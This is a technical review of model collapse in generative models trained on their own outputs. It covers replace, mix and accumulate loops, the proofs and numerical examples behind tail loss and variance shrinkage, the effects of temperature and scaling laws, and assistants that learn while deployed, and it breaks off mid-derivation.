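# Self-consuming training loops and model collapse, and what they mean for AI systems that learn while in use

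## What a self-consuming training loop is

In a self-consuming training loop, a model trains on data that it or an earlier version of it produced. These loops can arise by accident, when developers collect text or images from a web that already contains model output. Developers also create them on purpose, because generated data is convenient and can protect privacy in fields such as medicine. In theory and in experiments, models in these loops often lose rare cases and produce a narrower range of output with each round, which is called model collapse. Researchers disagree about what the term covers and how often the conditions for collapse occur outside the laboratory. The same questions arise for assistants that keep learning while in use, since much of their training data comes from their own conversations.

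### What a generative model learns

A generative model produces new data, such as text or images, that resemble the data it trained on. It does so by learning a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) uses p_data for the unknown distribution that the training data come from and p_θ for the model's own distribution. Training adjusts the model's parameters until p_θ is close to p_data. For any stretch of text, a large language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

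A program generates text by sampling from the model. It draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A hundred samples will contain common phrasings many times and unusual ones seldom or never. Developers can also set the "temperature" below 1, which makes likely tokens come up even more often than they would under the distribution the model learned.

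The rare cases make up the tail of a distribution, and together they may be a large share of the whole. If 1,000 rare surnames each account for one word in 10,000 in a collection of text, no single surname has much effect on a model's average quality, but together they make up a tenth of the text. For this reason, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) separates population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error over improbable real data only. Population risk can hold steady while tail risk rises. The paper adds that losing tail data can hurt already disadvantaged groups the most.

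### One loop, step by step

1. A developer gathers real data, meaning data that exist independently of the model, and trains a first model on them.
2. The developer samples from that model. The samples are synthetic data.
3. From the samples, perhaps together with other data, the developer assembles a new training set.
4. A second model trains on that set, and the process goes back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is one generation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the loop as a sequence of models, each trained on data that include samples from its predecessors. In that paper and in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024), every generation starts from scratch. Other researchers instead fine-tune an existing pre-trained model, training it a little further on the new data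 each time, which keeps every generation fairly close to a common starting point.

In the surname example, the loss comes from random sampling. Suppose the first model reproduces the frequency of every word perfectly, and the developer samples 10,000 words from it. Each rare surname should appear once on average, but the chance that a given surname does not appear at all is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Roughly 370 of the 1,000 surnames are therefore missing from the sample, while many of the others appear two or three times. If the second model trains on this sample alone and copies it perfectly, it gives the missing names a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain them. After two rounds about 53% of the names are gone, and after ten rounds about 84%. Rare surnames as a group still make up roughly a tenth of the text throughout, so tracking only that total would not reveal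 the loss.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that, for distributions over words, the number of training rounds before a model forgets a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Actual models are not perfect copiers. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat finite sampling as the primary source of error and name two others. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as a single bell curve is for data with two peaks, and more data does not fix this. The training procedure may also miss the best fit even where the model could represent the data.

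Developers also seldom use raw samples. They pick out the best images or use settings that favour typical outputs. Selecting what enters the next training set in this way is curation. Alemohammad and colleagues represent it with a number λ, where λ = 1 means sampling exactly as the model learned and λ = 0 means taking only the most typical outputs. In their experiments with image models, stronger selection kept image quality up but made diversity fall faster. This narrowing requires neither a goal in the model nor an incentive to narrow, because copying from finite samples removes rare cases and selecting among the copies removes more of them.

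### Replace, mix and accumulate

Step 3 leaves the developer a choice, and much of the dispute about model collapse turns on it.

In a **replace** loop, each model trains only on the newest outputs, as in the surname example. In a **mix** loop, every round combines new outputs with some real data. Alemohammad and colleagues distinguish mix loops that reuse one fixed set of real data from those that draw fresh real data each time. Fresh data can bring back any lost surname, but a fixed set can bring back only the surnames it contains.

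In an **accumulate** loop, each model trains on the original real data plus the output of every earlier generation. If every round adds as many samples as there were real data to begin with, the tenth model trains on a set that is one-tenth real and the hundredth on a set that is 1% real. The share of real data approaches zero, but the amount stays the same. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this design with replacement and argues that accumulation is closer to practice. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third.

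One formula covers all three. Shumailov and colleagues write the data for the next generation as a blend:

p_next = α · p_model + β · p_previous + γ · p_real, with α + β + γ = 1

Here p_model is the output of the newest model, p_previous is the data from the previous round, and p_real is the original distribution. Setting α = 1 gives a replace loop, and holding γ at a constant above zero gives a mix loop. In an accumulate loop that adds the same amount of data each round, γ is zero but β is t/(t + 1) after t rounds, so the real data remain in the old pool and each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total than the one before.

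Some designs fall between replacing and accumulating data. A developer can discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set every round, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe as halfway between the two. Alternatively, the pool of data can grow while each model trains on only a sample of it, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider perhaps the more realistic assumption. *SIGMA* (2026) notes that nearly all of this work studies a single model training on its own output or a fixed chain of teacher and student, whereas the synthetic data in circulation come from many models at once.

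### How the subject got its name

The terms for this effect date from mid-2023. In May, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Curse of Recursion* what would happen to later versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text online. The first version of the paper called the effect "model dementia". They dropped that phrase after readers objected that it trivialised a medical condition, and adapted "model collapse" from an older term, "mode collapse". Alemohammad's preprint, posted on 4 July, used the name Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease; autophagy means eating oneself. Richard Baraniuk, a co-author, told Rice Magazine in *AI's Mad Loops* that his group found this term more apt, but "model collapse" became the more common one.

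Nature published the Shumailov group's work in July 2024, with proofs for simple distributions and an experiment on a small language model. The preprint's abstract had attributed irreversible defects to the "use of model-generated content", while the Nature abstract more cautiously attributed them to "indiscriminate use". Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored the word "indiscriminate", and the idea spread that even small amounts of AI-written text would ruin future models. In *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the physics institute ICTP, Foffano puts the literature at hundreds of papers, with differing results.

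### What "collapse" refers to

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, often left implicit and sometimes changing within a single paper. Four of the eight matter most.

*Loss of the tail* is what happened to the surnames. The model still handles common cases and fails on rare ones.

*Shrinking variance* means that the whole spread of outputs narrows. In the extreme, it narrows to a single point, as when a face generator ends up producing nearly the same face every time. A model can lose the rare outputs in the tail of its distribution long before this happens and still produce a wide variety of ordinary ones.

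*Error that grows without limit* refers to population risk. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use this sense of collapse in their theory, so they say a loop has avoided collapse if the error rises over the generations but stays under some ceiling. Other authors count any rise above the error from training on real data alone as collapse.

In the sense of *more data ceasing to help*, collapse means that synthetic data change the scaling law, the regular relation by which a model's error falls as its training set grows. Adding data then improves the model less than it should, or not at all.

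The other definitions include a sudden large rise in error, the blurring together of distinct kinds of data, and outputs that nothing in the real data supports.

A training loop can collapse in one sense and not in another. When someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero and the error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the error grows because the centre of the curve wanders away from its true position, not because the variance shrinks. They also describe two groups drawing opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on a growing pool of real and synthetic faces, and the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because they counted any increase, while Gerstgrasser's group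 took the levelling-off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both the position paper and the accumulation paper, so they are judging a dispute they are part of. That does not affect the position paper's catalogue of definitions. They expect no runaway error in large models that train on accumulating data, but they do expect some of the tail to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

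Their list has not settled how to define model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes that a loop collapses if, as the rounds go on, the probability that the fitted parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones tends to one, even when each round's sample is very large. The argument for this definition is that theoretical work usually averages population risk over many hypothetical runs of the loop, while a developer has only one run. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a general definition, and adopts the term "knowledge collapse" for a continuous narrowing of ideas in society. Because that claim is about people as well as models, it needs different evidence.

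### Mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting

Model collapse is easy to confuse with mode collapse, an older failure of generative adversarial networks. In these systems, an image generator is trained to fool a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Sometimes the generator produces little besides a few images that the discriminator reliably accepts as real. This can happen within one training run, on entirely real data. Model collapse requires successive generations of models, though the end result may look similar.

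Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network trains on one task and then another, and the new training overwrites the old skill. Shumailov and colleagues say model collapse is different because later models do not forget earlier data but learn their predecessors' errors as if they were true. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), by contrast, defines forgetting to include any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output, which makes the degradation forgetting by definition. The paper calls this explanation tautological, and it does not help predict which cases a model will lose first.

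A more useful way to distinguish catastrophic forgetting from model collapse is by cause. In catastrophic forgetting, the new data differ from the old, and training on them displaces what the model learned earlier. In model collapse, the new data are meant to be the same as the old but are a slightly worse copy. Xie and Hu separate the two partly by type of model, placing forgetting mainly in classifiers, but language models also forget under repeated fine-tuning. Both can occur in a single model that keeps training on its own outputs.

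### The deployment-time learner

A deployment-time learner is in that position. Its developers repeatedly update its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on data from its own use. Users are part of the loop. The model answers a request, and the user reacts by thanking it, correcting it, asking again or leaving. A judge, meaning whatever makes the selection, then chooses which of the model's attempts to train it on. This training changes the weights, and the changed model goes back to its users. Its earlier answers have already affected many of them.

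Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a small version of the chain. A language model works through 30 tasks a day, such as finding a product in a simulated shop, and a simulated user comments on each attempt. At night a judge picks the lessons, and a small add-on to the model trains on them while the base model stays unchanged. The updated model starts the next day's tasks. Kongsilp used different judges in different runs, including the true outcome of the task, the user's stated verdict, the model's own opinion of its work, and a separate model that reads the user's reaction. Each night's training also replays the 150 most recent examples, so old lessons drop out as new ones come in. This is closer to replacing data than to accumulating it, and the frozen base model is the only permanent anchor.

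This loop differs from one that runs through the web in three ways. A generation can last a day, whereas a new large model may take months. Curation happens in every round because the judge is part of the design. The people in the loop can also change. A person may adopt the assistant's phrasing, come to share its opinions or stop asking for what it does badly. Such changes in what people write, believe or prefer are called user influence. Kongsilp's simplest simulated user does not pick up habits from the assistant because it follows a rule, saying "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase and staying silent a fifth of the time.

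Shumailov and colleagues conclude that records of genuine human interaction with AI systems will become more valuable as generated text fills the web, because these records still reflect the distribution of human data. For a model that learns while in use, its users' messages are such records. But they count as real data only to the extent that users wrote them independently of the model, which becomes less certain the longer someone has used it.

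## Theory of loops that replace their data each round

The rare surnames in the earlier example disappeared even though each model copied its data perfectly. Most mathematical work on replace loops assumes perfect copying, because random sampling is then the only source of error. Imperfect models and the usual settings for generating text cause further losses.

### How sampling removes rare cases

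Suppose an item, such as a word, has probability q under the current model, and the developer draws a dataset of M independent samples. Each draw misses the item with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^M. With M = 100 and q = 0.01, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When q is small, (1 − q)^M is close to e^(−Mq), so the probability of missing the item depends almost entirely on Mq, the expected number of appearances. The surnames, at one in 10,000 and with 10,000 samples, gave the same 37% because Mq was also 1. An item expected to appear three times is missing from about 5% of datasets, and one expected to appear ten times is missing from about one in 22,000.

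A perfect copier then gives every item a probability equal to its share of the sample, so a missed item is lost permanently, as the surnames were. The surviving items' probabilities also change. In the example with M = 100, the item appears exactly once in 37% of samples, twice in 18%, and three times or more in 8%. If it appears twice, it enters the next round at q = 0.02, and its chance of being missed in that round drops to 13%. Averaged over all possible samples, the item's probability is still exactly 0.01, but the next round can undo a gain but not a loss to zero.

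### Why the loop ends at a single outcome

Shumailov and colleagues treat the successive datasets as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the state is the make-up of the current dataset. A dataset whose M entries are all the same is an absorbing state, meaning that it reproduces itself forever, because the model trained on it gives that one item a probability of 1. From any other dataset there is some chance, perhaps tiny, of drawing M identical samples in the next round, so over endless rounds the loop ends at a single outcome with probability 1. In their Nature paper, they distinguish "early" collapse, when the tail disappears, from "late" collapse, when the model bears little resemblance to the original data.

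An item's chance of being the last one left equals its starting probability, q. Its probability, averaged over all possible runs, stays at q in every round. Each run ends with that probability at either 1 or 0, so the average can be q only if a fraction q of runs end at 1. A word that starts at 10% therefore has a one in ten chance of being the last word left.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved the same result for a simple language model that predicts the next token from a given context. They also calculated how fast variety declines, measuring it as the chance that two independent draws from the model differ. After m rounds with n samples each, this chance is on average (1 − 1/n)^m times its starting value. This is because two draws from the new model come from the same training example one time in n, and are then identical. Otherwise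 they differ as often as two draws from the old model. Variety halves about every 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, and about every 693,000 rounds with a million.

### Why the spread of a bell curve goes to zero

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar theorem for continuous data, using a Gaussian (bell curve) that is fitted repeatedly. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from the same number of samples, using the standard unbiased formulas. The original data can have any distribution, as long as the data points are not all identical. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the error, measured as the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution, grows without limit.

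In the first half of the theorem, the variance shrinks even though its estimate is unbiased, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this lowers the variance in a typical run. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. A rise followed by a fall leaves 0.75 of the starting variance, so a run with five rises and five falls has about 24% of it left after ten rounds. The average over all runs still equals the starting variance, because a few runs grow very large. For example, one run in 1,024 rises ten times in a row and ends up with 58 times the starting variance. These large runs become rarer every round. In the Gaussian loop, the factor stays close to 1 when the number of samples n is large, and the typical variance falls by only about one part in n per generation.

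*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* gives a formula for the average error in a simpler loop, where the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. After T generations, the expected squared error of the variance is ((1 + 2/n)^T − 1)σ⁴, where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100 and T = 1,000, that is about 400 million times σ⁴, although the typical variance has by then fallen below a ten-thousandth of σ². The average error is this large because of very rare runs, and a developer who ran the loop once would almost certainly end up with a distribution far narrower than the original.

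The centre of the curve takes a random step each generation with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the curve's current variance, so the steps get smaller as the curve narrows. Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the centre settles at a fixed value, which is generally wrong.

### The three sources of error

The effects described so far come from what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error, which disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity. The other two sources of error they name do not depend on the sample size.

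Functional expressivity error, which occurs when a model is too simple for its data, can on its own cause damage only once. For example, if a model can only represent bell curves, its first fit to the original data may be bad, but the next generation fits a bell curve to samples from a bell curve, so this source adds no further error. Functional approximation error, which can come from a bias in the optimisation method or from the choice of objective, can recur in every generation, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything.

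The sources of error also interact, so a larger model is not automatically safer in a loop. A more flexible model can match the true distribution better, but it can also fit the random quirks of a particular sample and pass them on. An overfitted model may put a lot of probability on regions where the training set had no examples, and its outputs from those regions then become training data for the next round.

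Errors that always point the same way do more harm than random ones because they add up, while random errors partly cancel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes the loop as a random walk, in which the length of each step depends on the number of samples and its direction on the estimation method.

The same framework gives the number of samples a developer would need to keep the error bounded while discarding all old data. If the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, round t adds 1/n_t to the expected squared error, where n_t is the number of samples in that round. With the same number every round, the total grows without limit. It still does, though slowly, if n_t rises in proportion to t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit. Sufficiently faster growth, such as t^1.1, gives a finite total. Doubling the sample each round keeps the error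 within twice what real data alone would give, but the tenth doubling requires 1,024 times the original amount. A substantially biased estimator needs faster sample growth than an unbiased one.

### How many generations the loss takes

Suresh and colleagues derived the link between a word's frequency and the time until a model forgets it from a formula for a perfect copier. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ·g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). Since g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k, survival depends on the ratio of λ to k. The bound is nearly exact for rare words in a large corpus, where it gives the following chances of survival.

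| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The researchers also ran the loop on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens per round with n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. Their proof covers only models that treat each word separately, but the bounds matched the surviving vocabulary of the models that use several words.

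For the bell curve, the estimated number of generations until the spread vanishes is roughly the number of samples in each generation. This estimate gives only the rough scale. With 100 samples per generation, the typical standard deviation is still about 60% of its original value after 100 generations, and it takes around 450 generations to fall to a tenth.

For a model that trains on trillions of tokens, sampling alone has a weak effect. A word with a million occurrences would survive hundreds of thousands of rounds, and developers of large models complete perhaps a few rounds a year. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time if models stay close to the best possible fit. Their argument does not extend to the rarest items. Every corpus contains names and facts that appear only once or twice, and the first row of the table applies to those. In a bigger corpus, items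 can make up a smaller share of the text and still be safe, but some will still be too rare.

Seddik and colleagues point to a second limit on this reassurance. A language model learns the probability of a token given its context, so the relevant sample size, n, is the number of times that context occurs. If a trillion-token corpus contains only 20 sentences about treating an obscure disease, n is 20 for that topic, and the variety of the model's answers about it halves in about 14 generations. They prove that complete collapse for one context takes on average at least on the order of n generations and at most on the order of n², and in their simulations it took close to n. Their analysis treats each context as learned separately. A neural network shares what it learns between similar contexts, which probably slows the loss, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

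### What the proofs assume

These proofs describe a pure replace loop, with no new data. They also assume that nobody selects among the outputs and that the target is fixed, so the model in round 50 is still judged against the distribution of the original data. Seddik and colleagues call this setting a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

The lack of new data affects the outcome most, because if each round included real data, the Markov chain would no longer have to end at a single item. Selection could slow or speed up the loss of variety, depending on what the selector prefers. If the target changes, as it may when users change, distance from the original data is no longer a clear measure of damage.

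Both theorems in the Nature paper establish where the loop must end up after infinitely many generations. Shumailov and colleagues write that complete collapse may or may not occur within a small number of steps. In practice, the rate of collapse matters more than the end state, and it depends heavily on how the developer samples.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p_i with p_i^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three outputs have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one round at a temperature of 0.9 changes them to 0.625, 0.289 and 0.085, a difference few people would notice. If each new model learns the previous model's output probabilities perfectly and samples at 0.9 again, the exponents multiply. After ten rounds the total exponent is (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.87, and the probabilities are about 0.875, 0.12 and 0.005.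 The most likely output is then about 170 times as probable as the least likely one, up from six times at the start.

This calculation does not involve random sampling or depend on M. Loss from sampling slows as the training set grows, but loss from a low temperature is as fast with a billion examples as with an infinite number. Low temperature is therefore the more serious problem for large models.

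Another common setting is top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9, the probabilities of the same three outputs become 0.667, 0.333 and 0 in a single round. Later rounds leave them unchanged because the first output alone does not reach 0.9. Temperature, by contrast, shrinks the tail gradually over many rounds.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analysed the long-run effect of temperature. Their loop adds each new output to a growing dataset, so the result does not depend on discarding old data. At any temperature below 1, however close to 1, most outputs end up with very little probability. In the limit of perfect learning, a single output ends up with all the probability from almost every starting point. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities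 more even, and in the replace example ten rounds at 1.1 give about 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. This makes rare cases more likely, but it does the same for everything else that is improbable, including mistakes and gibberish. In the limit, some outputs vanish and the rest become equally likely, so the original frequencies are lost here too.

If the training errors have no consistent direction, their model may drift only a limited distance from the original data at a temperature of exactly 1, and a larger initial dataset reduces the drift. They compare the loop at this temperature to a marginally stable system in engineering, which even a small persistent push can destabilise. They also think it very unlikely that every model whose text reaches the public web samples at a temperature of 1.

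### How the loss changes scaling laws

Developers use scaling laws to estimate how much more data will improve a model. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives how such a law changes when the data's tail is missing. It assumes that items follow Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies well. Under this law, the item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β) for some β above 1. An item can be a word, or a skill that some problems require. The paper's simplest learner is a lookup table that answers correctly on every item it has seen and fails on all others, so its error is the total probability of the unseen items. With T real samples, this error falls in proportion to T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. For β = 1.5, c is one third, so a thousand times more data cuts the error to a tenth.

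If the data instead come from a generator trained on T₀ real samples, items with a probability far below 1/T₀ are mostly missing, which cuts off the tail at a rank of around T₀^(1/β). The learner's error then scales as T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), and the second term does not shrink however many samples the generator produces. With β = 1.5 and T₀ = 1 million, the cut falls at around rank 10,000 and the second term is about 0.01, ignoring constants. A billion generated samples reduce the first term to 0.001, but the total is still about 0.011, which is collapse in the sense that more data stops helping.

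For a chain of n generations, Dohmatob and colleagues add the second term n times, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. For pure resampling, this probably overestimates the error, since an item that is already gone cannot disappear again. Applying the survival rate of Suresh and colleagues to the same Zipf distribution with β = 1.5 gives a lost probability after five generations that is about 1.5 times that after one, rather than five times. Either way, the error floor rises with each generation, and only larger samples in the earlier generations can lower it.

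Temperature also changes the exponent. Sampling at temperature τ turns β into β′ = β/τ, so a temperature of 0.9 raises the exponent from 1.5 to about 1.67 and makes the tail steeper. The error then falls with the amount of data T as T^(−(β−1)/β′). (The paper gives β′ as smaller than β, but its conclusion that learning slows down requires β′ to be larger.) After one round at 0.9, the error falls as T^(−0.30), compared with T^(−0.33) for real data. After ten rounds it falls as T^(−0.12), so a thousand times more data only about halves it.

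The group tested the prediction on two neural networks. A transformer trained to compute greatest common divisors from another model's answers failed to learn some divisors that it would have learned from correct data. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved less with more data when it trained on generated Wikipedia text, and less again in the next generation. The Llama experiment combined a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.9 with finite samples and imperfect fine-tuning. The results match the predicted shape of the curve but cannot show how much each cause contributed.

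### Predicting the loss of a rare group

A developer with a particular model and budget needs to know the probability of collapse over a given number of rounds, which neither limit theorems nor scaling laws provide. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) try to forecast this probability without running the whole loop at every setting. They use mix loops of six rounds, in which each training set has 128 examples, some of them fresh real data and the rest output from the previous model. In many runs they also add random noise to the generated examples. They define a core of the most typical members of a rare group, and a run fails if the final model produces core examples at less than half the proper rate.

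The forecast has two parts. The first is the number of rare examples in the next training set, which has an exactly known probability distribution given the current model's output probabilities. The second is what a particular kind of generator learns from a set with, say, four rare examples. Theory does not predict this, so the researchers measured it by training many models once each on sets with different counts. They combined the two parts over six rounds to calculate a probability of failure, which they fixed before running the test loops. In a check on 2,178 settings with an idealised learner, the exact distribution gave an average error of 0.49 percentage points, against 1.85 for a bell-curve approximation.

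They tried the method on ten types of generator with simple two-dimensional data. For nine, the forecasts of core failure were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method that turns noise into samples by fixed steps, the error was 16.4 points. Its outputs drifted further from the data every round, and by the sixth round 47% of those on the rare side were outliers. Training a model once does not reveal this kind of drift. The method is also not strictly "single-generation", because the researchers first ran short pilot loops of up to five rounds at a few settings to obtain realistic earlier models.

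In a test with small pictures of clothing, T-shirts were common and bags made up 20%. Each training set had 72 real images and 56 generated ones with noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the model's output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise had pushed some T-shirts into the bag category and scattered the typical bags. As with the surnames, tracking only the total would have missed the problem.

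These experiments are small, which limits what a developer of large models can learn from them. In a set of 128 examples, a group with a 5% share has about six members, so the forecasts are comparable to conditions in a large corpus only for things that appear there a handful of times.

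## Theory of loops that keep or add real data

Shumailov and colleagues proved that collapse is certain in replace loops, where it means that the output narrows to a single value. Developers can also keep the original data or add new real data each round, and theorems about such loops have led to a dispute over whether collapse is inevitable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that collapse does not happen when data accumulate, in the sense that the error stays below a fixed limit. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different loops and different quantities.

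### Where π²/6 comes from

The clearest comparison uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. The real data follow y = x·w* plus noise of variance σ², where w* is the vector of true weights. A developer collects T real examples and estimates the weights by least squares. The first model's average squared error, excluding the noise that no model could predict, is σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 10 inputs and 111 examples, that is 0.1σ². The first model then labels the same inputs, the developer adds fresh noise to the labels, and the second model trains on these noisy labels.

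In a replace loop, every round adds an independent error as large as the first, so after n rounds the error is n times the first model's. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved this in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024). Gerstgrasser's group kept the same setting but let the data accumulate. In round n the training set then has n blocks of equal size, and the least-squares estimate is the average of the estimates from the separate blocks. The n − 1 older blocks average out to the previous model's weights, w_(n−1). The newest block gives those weights plus a new error e_n. So

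w_n = ((n − 1)/n) · w_(n−1) + (1/n) · (w_(n−1) + e_n) = w_(n−1) + e_n/n

With accumulation, the error from round n has weight 1/n, or 1/n² after squaring. After n rounds, the total is the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n². As n grows, this sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645. In the example, the error after 100 rounds is 10σ² with replacement and 0.163σ² with accumulation. If the developer instead discards old data and generates a larger synthetic set each round, the error from round n has weight 1/n after squaring. The total is then 0.52σ² after 100 rounds and grows without limit.

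The theorem assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and at least d + 2 examples per round. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models. Dey and Donoho had also worked on the regression paper, so this is not an independent check. The generality is plausible, though, because in many statistical methods an estimate from a large sample is roughly the truth plus an average of small errors, one per data point, and the argument about blocks then also applies.

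The same weights apply to the perfect copier. With 100 samples per round, a replace loop keeps on average 37% of the original variety after 100 rounds, while an accumulate loop keeps more than 98% however long it runs. In the accumulate loop, a surname that appeared once in the first real sample stays in the pool, but its frequency drifts. Over many rounds, the standard deviation of this drift reaches about 80% of the starting frequency, so rare items can have large errors even when the average error is bounded.

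### Why bounded error does not mean improvement

After 100 rounds, the developer with accumulating data has 11,100 examples and an error of 0.163σ². The same number of real examples would give an error of about 0.0009σ², 180 times lower. Even the 111 original examples alone would do better than the full dataset, with an error of 0.1σ². *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares this to bootstrapping, a method that resamples one dataset many times. Bootstrapping helps statisticians estimate uncertainty, but it cannot create information that the dataset lacks. If collapse is defined as the point where more data stops helping, this loop has collapsed, even though its error is bounded.

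In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved that, for regression, even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. A simpler problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, and 1% of the data come from a generator whose mean is off by 0.1. The mean of the blended data is then off by 0.001, which adds one millionth to the squared error whatever the size of the dataset. Random sampling adds 1/n for n examples, so the two parts are equal at a million examples. At a billion, the total is still about one millionth, roughly a thousand times the error from a billion real examples.

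The error floor in the generator example is compatible with the accumulation theorem. Gerstgrasser's group fixed the amount of data per round, let the number of rounds grow, and found a ceiling on the error. In the generator example, the dataset grows while the generator's mistakes stay the same, and the error has a floor. An error of one millionth may be acceptable, but collecting another 999 million examples may still be a waste. The floor falls if the synthetic share shrinks towards zero or if the generator improves.

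The accumulation theorem also assumes that errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the generation settings shift the estimate by a constant amount b in every synthetic round. After 100 rounds, a replace loop has drifted by 99b. In an accumulate loop, round n shifts the estimate by only b/n, so the drift is about 4.2b, but it keeps growing without limit because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... diverges. This fits the result of Marchi and colleagues that a low temperature concentrates a growing dataset on one output. Gerstgrasser's group called their design "maximally pessimistic" in some sense because it adds synthetic data without any control, but it optimistically assumes that the original corpus survives intact and that nobody samples in a biased way.

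### How much real data a mix loop needs

Seddik and colleagues analysed a mix loop in their simple language model. Each round uses the same N real examples of a context plus n samples from the latest model, and drops older synthetic data. They proved an upper bound on the expected distance between the first model and any later one. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, but it rises steeply with n. It guarantees a small distance only if n is no larger than roughly the logarithm of N, and they concluded that there should be far less synthetic data than real data.

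That condition is sufficient, but probably much stricter than necessary. The same paper has an exact formula for the average variety of the model's output, which gives a much smaller long-run loss. With N = 100, the first model loses 1% of the true distribution's variety just by training on a finite sample. Adding unlimited synthetic data raises the eventual loss to only about 1.5%. In the group's simulations with N = 100, the distance from the first model grew with n, but the spread of the probabilities hardly changed.

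Keeping old synthetic data is no substitute for keeping the real data. In simulations, training each model on the output of several recent models only delayed collapse to one token. When each model instead drew its 10 training samples from all earlier generations, including the real data, only one run in a hundred had collapsed after 500 rounds.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of loop for generative models more broadly. According to He and colleagues, the loop avoids collapse if the proportion of synthetic data is small. The perfect copier needs no such limit, because its errors have no preferred direction and the real data keep correcting them. But suppose a learner exaggerates, turning any deviation in its training data into one 1.2 times as large. If a share α of each training set is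 real, the deviation changes by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − α) per round, so it dies out only if α is more than one sixth. A learner that instead adds a constant shift b each round settles at a distance of b(1 − α)/α, which is b when half the data are real and 99b when 1% are. Neither Seddik's nor Bertrand's result gives a safe percentage for a large language model, since that depends on how the model distorts its data.

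### How to weigh new real data

A fixed set of real data limits what the loop can learn. A study by He and colleagues looked at developers who collect new real data every round but cannot keep the old. They give the example of California's privacy law, which lets users ask platforms to keep their personal information only for a limited time. Each round, the developer trains on n new real examples and m synthetic ones from the previous model, giving the real examples a total weight of w and the synthetic ones 1 − w.

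For the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, let V be the expected squared error after many rounds. The synthetic data inherit the previous model's error and add sampling error of their own, so

V = w²/n + (1 − w)² · (V + 1/m)

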